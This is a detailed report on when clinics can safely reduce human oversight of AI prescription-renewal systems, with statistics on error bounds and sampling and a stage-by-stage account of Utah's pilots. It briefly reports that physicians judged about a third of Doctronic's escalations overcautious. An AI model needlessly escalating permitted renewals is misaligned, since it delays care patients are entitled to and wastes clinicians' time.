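The Swedish mammography trial is the largest test of this idea so far and had a good result, but at least one radiologist still checked every image. A renewal system that sent only the doubtful cases to a reviewer would let the rest take effect without any human review.

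## Deciding when to reduce supervision and when to restore it

Checking every decision is expensive, so a clinic will want to stop once it safely can. When it moves from sign-off to retrospective review, it can no longer block a bad renewal, but it still learns about the errors its reviewers catch. When it moves to sampled review, it stops learning about most of those errors. It therefore needs evidence that serious errors are rare before it gives up sign-off, and before it starts sampling, it needs to know that it would still notice if they became common.

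### What a run of clean cases shows

A system that has handled 250 renewals without a serious error may still make them, because a rare error may not have come up yet. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how common such errors could be. If each case has the same probability p of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

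(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, with 1,000 renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Surgeons have made the mistake the rule guards against. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a rate of these outcomes as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

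To show that the serious error rate is below 0.1%, a clinic needs 3,000 cases with no serious error, or about 4,700 if one serious error occurs. Even a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a serious error.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly they looked, and for how long. If reviewers catch only 40% of serious errors, the upper limit after 250 apparently clean cases is 3 ÷ (0.4 × 250) = 3% instead of 1.2%. The cases must also resemble future ones. If 1,250 clean renewals are spread evenly over five classes of drug, the clinic has only 250 cases per class, so the upper limit for each class is 1.2%.

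The upper limit is close to a worst case, so a clinic that treats it as the expected rate may make a bad decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can mislead when used in later calculations. A clinic that used 1.2% in the harm formula would expect 12 serious errors a day and probably reject the system, although a far safer system would produce the same run without serious errors. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the results with earlier knowledge, such as findings from a silent trial.

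With so little data, though, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After 250 clean cases, two standard choices that assume almost nothing give expected rates of about 0.4% and 0.2%, and a developer could choose more optimistic assumptions than either. A clinic could reasonably use the rule of three to decide when to advance and a Bayesian estimate to weigh harms against benefits.

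### Agreement with doctors

Because serious errors are rare, a clinic will also want to track how often the system and a doctor agree (concordance), which it can measure much sooner. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If they agree in 950 of 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 93% to 96%.

However precisely the clinic measures concordance, it isn't a measure of safety. The system and the doctor may both approve warfarin because both are reading last night's record. If doctors approve 90% of requests, a system that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time and miss every dangerous request. Disagreements also differ in severity, as with these two imaginary systems:

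| Result in 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the doctor | 95 | 95 |
| Escalates a renewal the doctor would approve | 5 | 1 |
| Renews a drug the doctor would stop | 0 | 4 |

A clinic should report the two kinds of disagreement separately, because System A wastes a little of the doctors' time while System B might injure up to four patients. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of proposed renewals but only 69% of escalations, and considered the other escalations overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

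The clinic also has to know how often doctors agree with each other. A concordance of 95% is poor if two doctors would agree in 99% of the same cases, and good if they would agree in 92%. The clinic can measure this by having two doctors independently decide the same requests without seeing the system's answer. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies in its sandbox to publish this comparison every quarter, along with the results that triggered each move to a new phase.

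A system that disagrees with doctors no more often than they disagree with each other may still be making mistakes no doctor would make, so matching that baseline isn't enough. Disagreements between doctors may be as minor as whether to renew a prescription for 30 days or 90. An independent panel can grade the severity of each disagreement without knowing which decision came from the system. The panel should also check a random sample of the agreements, because reviewing only disagreements would miss errors that the doctor and the system share.

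A clinic has a reasonable case for giving up sign-off if the panel finds that the system disagrees with doctors no more often or severely than doctors disagree with each other, and if the system has handled enough clean cases in each class of drug. The clinic should also have measured how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting some. The speed of review after sign-off ends also matters, because a doctor who reads a renewal within an hour can often still cancel it. The clinic can use statistics to estimate the remaining uncertainty, but it has to decide how much to accept.

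### Finding errors in a sample

If reviewers check a random 10% of decisions and recognize every serious error they see, then on average the first one they see is the tenth to occur. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they see none of the first ten, and about a 5% chance that they see none of the first 28.

If reviewers also miss some of the errors in front of them, the average rises:

average errors by the time reviewers find one = 1 ÷ (share reviewed × share caught)

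Reviewers who check 10% of decisions and catch 40% of the errors in them will find their first error after an average of 25 have occurred. The clinic can use the formula to choose how many decisions to review. If it will tolerate an average of five serious errors by the time it finds one, and its reviewers catch 90%, it has to review 1 ÷ (5 × 0.9), or about 22% of decisions. It can't count unreviewed decisions as error-free, so if reviewers check 1,000 out of 10,000 decisions and find nothing, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

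A clinic can find more errors with the same effort by checking risky decisions more often, such as renewals for patients with failing kidneys. Imagine 1,000 decisions with ten serious errors, eight of them among 200 decisions that the clinic considers high-risk. Reviewers have time for 100:

| Sample | High-risk decisions reviewed | Other decisions reviewed | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
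| Random | 20 | 80 | 1.0 |
| High-risk only | 100 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Mostly high-risk | 80 | 20 | 3.25 |

The high-risk sample reveals the most errors, but only of the kind the clinic expected. If an update broke the handling of statins, reviewers who looked only at high-risk drugs would miss it. The mixed sample reveals nearly as many errors and includes some lower-risk decisions. It also lets the clinic estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found among the high-risk decisions as 2.5 (200 ÷ 80) and each error found among the others as 40 (800 ÷ 20). The estimate will be rough because so few low-risk decisions are reviewed.

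The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. A second AI system could read every decision and pass the suspicious ones to a doctor, but doctors would still need to read a random sample in case both systems make the same mistake.

### Looking at the results more than once

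Testing a system repeatedly until it passes gives it many chances to pass by luck. Suppose advancement requires at least 95 agreements in 100 cases, and the system's true agreement rate is only 90%. The system has about a 6% chance of passing a single test. If a clinic tests it on 100 new cases each month, the system has about a 51% chance of passing at least once within a year.

Checking the data repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm about harm. When there is no real difference, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five tests on accumulating data have about a 14% chance of at least one. To limit this risk, researchers running drug trials often fix the number of checks in advance and require much stronger evidence at the early ones.

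Other stopping rules let a clinic check after every case, like the method for detecting software crashes described earlier. Suppose the clinic considers a serious error rate of 0.1% acceptable and 0.5% unacceptable. It keeps a running score that starts at 1:

1. After each serious error, it multiplies the score by 5, because such an error is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate.
2. After each clean case, it multiplies the score by 0.995 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.996, because a clean case is slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate.
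3. It restores supervision if the score ever reaches 20.

The clinic would restore supervision if the second serious error came within the first 57 cases, the third within 459 or the fourth within 861. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1% or lower, this rule has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever causing a false alarm, however often the clinic checks the results.

If the true rate is 0.5%, the rule takes about 900 cases on average to trigger, and by then four or five patients have been exposed to serious errors. A clinic that considers this too many could halt the system after any death or severe injury it might have caused, and use the running score for less severe errors.

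People who have spent a year on a rollout may be slow to apply such rules. Large drug trials often address the same problem with a data and safety monitoring board of clinicians and statisticians who have no stake in the product. The board sees the results for each group, which the researchers usually don't, and recommends whether to continue the trial. In 2002, one such board recommended stopping an American trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women about three years early, after breast cancers crossed a limit set in advance.

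A board overseeing an AI rollout would need data from the system's logs and either the power to halt the rollout or a promise that the hospital will follow its advice. Utah's medical licensing board had neither when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State offices refused because physicians were still involved in every refill decision, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026). That was a fair reason, but it will not apply once physicians stop approving each refill.

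### Using the rollout as a trial

A hospital group can use the order in which its clinics change to create the control group that most staged rollouts lack. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start one after another in random order. This small example tests the move from sign-off to retrospective review:

| Clinic | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Sign-off | Retrospective | Retrospective | Retrospective |
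| East | Sign-off | Sign-off | Retrospective | Retrospective |
| South | Sign-off | Sign-off | Sign-off | Retrospective |

In February, researchers can compare North with the two clinics still using sign-off, and each clinic with its own earlier results. A bad flu season that month would affect all three clinics, so researchers are less likely to blame the new method for its effects. The order is random because the most enthusiastic clinic might otherwise go first. A real trial would need many more clinics, because one unusual clinic among three could distort the result.

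The design suits a hospital group that can train staff at only a few sites at a time. Its main weakness is that retrospective review becomes more common over the course of the study, so researchers have to separate the effect of the review from the effects of everything else that changes during that time. The steps also have to be long enough for harm to appear. If injuries take six months to appear, monthly steps will move every clinic to retrospective review before anyone sees the results.

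If the group can keep some clinics on sign-off throughout, an ordinary randomized trial avoids the first problem. It also keeps some patients protected while researchers wait for slow harms to appear.

### Drift

All this evidence describes one system under one set of conditions, and both can change. Drift is a change in performance caused by changes in the patients, data or medical practice. In April 2020, Michigan Medicine turned off the Epic Sepsis Model because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The extra alerts were easy to notice, but staff might not have noticed if the model had started producing too few.

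RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes an earlier FDA request for ways to detect drift in inputs and outputs. For a renewal system, the inputs include patients' ages and the share of missing blood tests, and the outputs include the share of requests it escalates. A clinic can detect changes in these much sooner than changes in rare errors. If a system normally escalates 30% of 1,000 daily requests, the daily figure will usually vary by chance between 27% and 33%. A fall to 24% in one day strongly suggests that something has changed, whereas a doubling of a 0.1% error rate might take weeks to detect. Doctors still need to check a sample of requests, because the system could escalate the wrong ones while the share stays at 30%.

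### Changes to the underlying model

Many AI products run on a language model that another company supplies and updates, and the product's maker may not know that the model has changed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists these third-party updates among the features that the FDA thinks may distinguish generative AI devices from traditional software.

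These changes can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. Those models are old and the task isn't medical, but a product built on GPT-4 could have changed as much without its maker editing any code.

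According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and has asked how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to model updates. A contract might require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give notice before retiring it. The maker could also run the same few hundred test cases every night and investigate if the answers change more than they usually do between runs.

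After an update, a clinic can re-test the system in steps:

1. It runs the fixed test cases, including every hard stop.
2. It gives the old and new versions the same past requests, and doctors examine the decisions that differ. If 60 of 5,000 decisions change, they read 60 cases instead of 5,000.
3. It runs the new version silently on live requests.
4. It puts the new version under sign-off for a set number of cases before reducing supervision again.

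The comparison in step 2 saves a lot of work, but it misses errors that both versions make. A maker may have advance authorization for some updates, but the clinic still has to check the new version on its own patients. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after a hospital adopts it, and that the changes may get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

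Frequent updates also limit how low an error rate a clinic can demonstrate. A clinic that handles 20 renewals a day sees about 1,800 in three months. If the model changes every three months, even a perfect record supports an upper limit no lower than 3/1,800, or 0.17%, on each version's error rate. To support a lower limit, the clinic has to assume that evidence from the old version still applies, pool its results with other clinics', or accept fewer updates.

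### Restoring supervision

A clinic can restore supervision one stage at a time or all at once. If reviewers find a few minor errors, reviewing a larger sample may be enough. If they find one serious error that they can't explain, the clinic should return to sign-off or switch the system off until they can explain it.

Restoring sign-off takes staff the clinic may no longer have. Suppose the system handles 700 prescription renewals a day on its own. Checking them at three minutes each would take 35 hours of doctors' time a day, so the clinic needs either spare staff or a plan for which patients can wait. It also has to trace the patients affected, since switching off the software doesn't cancel prescriptions already sent. To do that, it needs a log of which version of the system made each decision and what data it used.

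A narrower restriction is to remove the task that caused the concern. The Insider, a Russian news site summarizing an Associated Press report, reports that several drugs, including one for an irregular heartbeat, came off Doctronic's list after safety complaints. Doctors were still checking every decision then. The Insider doesn't mention any injuries, so the scope seems to have been narrowed during supervised use, when this is easiest to do.

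### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give some idea of how often and how soon makers of medical AI have to correct their products. A recall may mean removing a product or fixing it in place. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. When the study ended, 108 recalls were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

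Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route. That figure may exaggerate how early problems appear, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. After accounting for this, they estimated that a device had a 3.4% chance of recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, so the risk was still highest in the first year.

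Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorization. A clinic that reduced supervision after five good months would therefore have done so before most of these recalls.

| Study of clinical performance | Devices | Recalled |
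|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of the others, but other differences between the devices may explain part of this. After adjusting for these differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a 39% higher risk of recall for devices with no information, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with 2.8 times the odds of recall for devices without reported validation. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

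Neither study can give a failure rate for prescribing agents. About three quarters of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied were for radiology. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only products, so faulty hardware may explain many of the recalls. Software may also look safer than it is, because makers can correct faults with ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the makers had labeled them as recalls.

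### Harm that nobody reports

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and nurses. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports. Still, a hospital that relied on these sources for early warning could have received no warning for about half of the devices before the recall.

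A large number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. In 2021, Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured by November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

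These reports are unconfirmed, and the device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but calculating an injury rate would also require knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators likewise advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

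Reports may also omit software details an investigator needs, such as the version in use. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to change its reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, including unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and real patients, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

These gaps matter for a trade-off the FDA is considering. Covington reports that the agency has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, likes the idea because it would save companies time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. The FDA may get that evidence if it requires makers to have independent clinicians review a sample of decisions, but is unlikely to if it mainly waits for reports. If an AI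 system wrongly renews a patient's warfarin and she bleeds, her doctor may report a side effect of the drug, or nothing at all, without knowing that software renewed the prescription.

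## Utah's prescribing pilots, stage by stage

Utah has approved several pilots in which a doctor must at first approve each prescription an AI system writes, and later only a sample is meant to be reviewed. The state publishes agreements, letters and some results, so anyone can follow the rollout. In the latest reports on the two pilots whose phase is known, doctors were still approving every prescription, although early headlines had suggested that AI was already prescribing on its own.

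### What the sandbox waives

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's regulatory sandbox, which suspends some rules for a named company for a limited time, under conditions. The Utah Legislature set it up to study the risks, benefits and policy implications of AI, so the state could write better rules.

A company applies in eight steps, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It submits a short proposal and then a long one. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical expertise assess the long proposal. The company also demonstrates the product, and the Office tries to make it fail. The relief that the company and the Office negotiate can include exemptions, capped penalties, or time to fix a violation before any penalty. The Office describes the long proposal as typically 20 to 50 pages, but the one published with Doctronic's agreement is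 ten pages.

That agreement is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". Under it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing won't take action against:

- Doctronic, for authorizing renewals without a license
- Doctronic, for departing from parts of the telehealth law, such as the duty to keep a medical record available to each patient
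- clinicians, for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI system decided, if they have no direct contact with the patient

Everything else stays in force, including privacy law, patients' right to sue, and the federal rules that critics say the pilot breaks. The FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

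The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, so its first term ends in late October 2026. Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Either Doctronic or the Office can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason.

### A renewal from request to pharmacy

Consider a woman in rural Utah who takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the drug list attached to the agreement, and has no refills left. Doctronic's system would handle her request like this:

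1. It tells her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data, and how to complain to the state. She has to acknowledge this before continuing.
2. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
4. It looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
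5. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests, and whether the drug is working.
6. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates.
7. The prescription reaches her pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Becker's Hospital Review reported a temporary price of $4 per renewal.

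The system is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The agreement also requires escalation when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" but doesn't list them. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a second AI model reviews every conversation.

The process has two weak points. If the system can't read the woman's label in step 3, it gives her an email address for technical support rather than referring her to a clinician, and she may run out of tablets. If her cardiologist stopped the apixaban this morning, step 4 may miss the change. Dispensing records can show a drug as active after a doctor has discontinued it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The renewal would then depend on whether she mentions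 the change when the system questions her.

### Doctronic's three phases

Part 3C of Schedule B, the company's proposal, divides the rollout like this:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

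Sources differ on whether the 250 is a total or applies to each class of medicine. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, wrote that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients processed through the system and doesn't mention classes, so its 250 is a total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class count would require doctors to review at least 2,250 prescriptions. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing and may have later agreed to a stricter rule.

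The agreement also names "benchmarks", such as the approval rate and the concordance between physicians and the AI system, but sets no target for any of them. Under its terms, Doctronic could move to Phase 2 after the 250th patient regardless of how well the system had performed. State officials have since written, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the system must first demonstrate consistent safety. They can also cancel the pilot, but they will be judging the results without a standard set in advance.

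Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company samples 10% of cases in Phase 2, which would mean reviewing about 100 patients' renewals instead of 1,000. The agreement requires review of every decision in that phase, so Fierce's version is wrong unless the state has amended the agreement.

None of the three phases requires the patient count to restart when the software changes. If Doctronic updated its system after the 240th patient, the new version would need sign-off for only ten more patients.

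### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system proposed renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed, as noted earlier, with 91% of those proposals and 69% of the escalations. If all of the remaining 28% of cases were clinical escalations, 100 requests would divide roughly like this:

| AI system's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
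|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

Overall, the physicians agreed with about 85% of decisions. The six disputed renewals matter most, because without sign-off they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. In those cases the reviewing physician wanted more information, and a second physician then looked at the request.

Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This count is generous because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first disputed, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second physician might also have disputed some of the renewals that the first approved.

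Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Fierce calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. The pilot was still in Phase 1, so the results probably come from no more than about 250 patients, though some asked for several renewals. If there were 180 proposed renewals (72% of 250), the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 86% and 94%.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides don't give the figures. They also list an independent evaluation as "initiated", without a result.

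About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its system and the physicians as minor to moderate at worst. These results are reassuring, but physicians were approving every renewal, so the results can't show that the system would be safe without that approval. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the Office thinks the pilot's guardrails greatly limit the risk to ordinary users.

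The pilot had only anecdotal evidence of benefit at that point, because the Office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. The anecdotes included patients using the service at night or in their own language.

Doctronic's plan doesn't include a silent trial. Its proposal relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that both founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a drug, so the study was weak evidence that the system could handle renewals, and its results aren't directly comparable to the 91% from live renewals. A silent trial would have tested the system on renewal requests before any patient depended on the result.

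Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many escalations overcautious. Patients might wait less, but the system would no longer be the one the physicians had reviewed. The looser version might renew some of the 19 requests in 100 that the original was right to escalate. Doctronic could check for this by comparing the two versions on old requests, as described earlier.

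### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of it only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that people who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

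The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing pointed out that physicians were approving every renewal, and said that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have made its recommendation at a public meeting.

The two sides disagree partly about what ordinary care is like. The board described how doctors ought to handle refills. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described a common practice in which a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and may not look closely at each patient's recent blood tests. The Office admits that national data on this are limited. If it is right, Doctronic's questions may be more thorough than many clinicians' reviews. But a clinician can usually open the chart when something looks odd, whereas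 Doctronic's system may have no chart to open. The Office also acknowledges in the memorandum that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's sole purpose.

Fierce reports that the state and the board have since formed a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

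### The May memorandum

The Office's memorandum of May 6 considered three rules for access to patients' health records:

| Option | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment |
| B | Recommend these steps, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C | Add no new rule |

The Office recommended B. It worried that A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But under A, anyone without a record could still get a renewal by accepting the free appointment, so A would exclude far fewer people.

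Its other arguments for B are also weak. According to the memorandum, the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors check with regular blood tests. The Office also relied on a physician reviewing every renewal before it goes out, but that review ends with Phase 1.

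Its proposals for riskier drugs were much stricter:

| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate after any "yes"; require current blood tests, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year |
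| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew short courses autonomously; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

Programmers could write most of these rules as simple hard stops. For example, the system would have to stop if the woman on apixaban had no current blood test on file. For these drugs, the rules also require Doctronic to obtain part of the patient's health record, which the Office had declined to require in general.

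The memorandum also covered the company's terms of service, which say Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Office proposed removing that clause and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals. It also wanted to lift the cap on damages, which is the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Even without these terms, patients would still face the unsettled liability law described earlier.

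The state's slides list several "pilot enhancements": better health-record requirements, clearer liability terms, a clarified process for certain drugs, and one drug removed. The slides give only headings, so they don't show whether Doctronic adopted every rule in the memorandum or whether the damages cap is gone. The state did narrow the drug list, but sources differ on how many drugs it removed. The slides list one, HealthDay reports two, and The Insider mentions several.

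### Legion Health

Legion Health's pilot covers only renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's published summary of the terms, the system may not renew controlled substances or antipsychotics. It must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. These limits are more specific than Doctronic's general thresholds.

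Legion's pilot must also meet numerical thresholds to advance. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and must agree with more than 98% of the decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine. The pilot then moves to reviews of monthly random samples.

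The first test would usually stop a mediocre system. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has only about a 13% chance of passing, compared with about 89% for one with a true rate of 99%. The second test is very strict, since even a system with a true rate of 99% would fail it more than half the time.

This standard may be unrealistically high. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate for proposed renewals would have failed both tests, though state officials say its physicians disagree with each other just as often. Legion's narrower list may make agreement easier. But if two doctors would agree on only 95% of Legion's requests, the system could reliably pass only if reviewers tended to accept whatever it proposed. The criteria, as summarized, also count an unnecessary escalation the same as a renewal for a patient with mania.

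### Nolla Health and the other October pilots

Nolla Health's system goes further than a renewal system because it decides on a patient's first prescription. The pilot began on October 5, 2026, and covers adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The system then scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels.

The drugs are much less dangerous than many on Doctronic's list. HealthDay reports that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, it also excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. An app can't detect either condition from a photograph of a face, so these exclusions depend on patients'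 answers.

Nolla's stages are smaller than Doctronic's:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| 2 | The next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser puts stage 2 at about 500 patients. That figure may be the total for the first two stages, since HealthDay and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* both report 400 for stage 2.

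According to Cybernews, two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription in the first stage. Nolla must report how often the physicians agree with the system and must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Patients also check in weekly, so the company should hear about a bad reaction fairly quickly.

Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. NDTV Profit reports that the company claims over 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests. No independent source appears to have confirmed these figures.

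Nolla met with the medical licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay. These steps address complaints that, in Doctronic's pilot, the state hadn't consulted the board and the company's own doctors judged its system.

The state approved two more pilots at about the same time. August AI would renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy to women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This requirement improves on Doctronic's contract, under which the phases change with the number of patients.

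| Pilot | Latest known phase |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Phase 1, with sign-off, about seven months after the January 2026 launch |
| Legion Health | Not stated in the state's summary |
| Nolla Health | Stage 1, with sign-off, from October 5, 2026 |
| August AI | Approved by early October 2026; no start reported |
| Expect Fitness | Approved by early October 2026; no start reported |

Doctronic's pilot has progressed slowly given its 12-month term. Without an extension, the agreement could expire before the company sends any autonomous renewals. The state's caution has protected patients but left Utah with almost no evidence about the later phases.

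### What each stage can establish

If a stage produces no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common they could still be:

| Pilot | Limit after sign-off | Limit after both stages of full review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 1.2% (250 patients) | 0.24% (1,250 patients) |
| Legion Health | 1.2% (250 requests) | 0.24% (1,250 requests) |
| Nolla Health | 3% (100 patients) | 0.6% (500 patients) |

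These are best cases, because reviewers may miss errors and the software may change.

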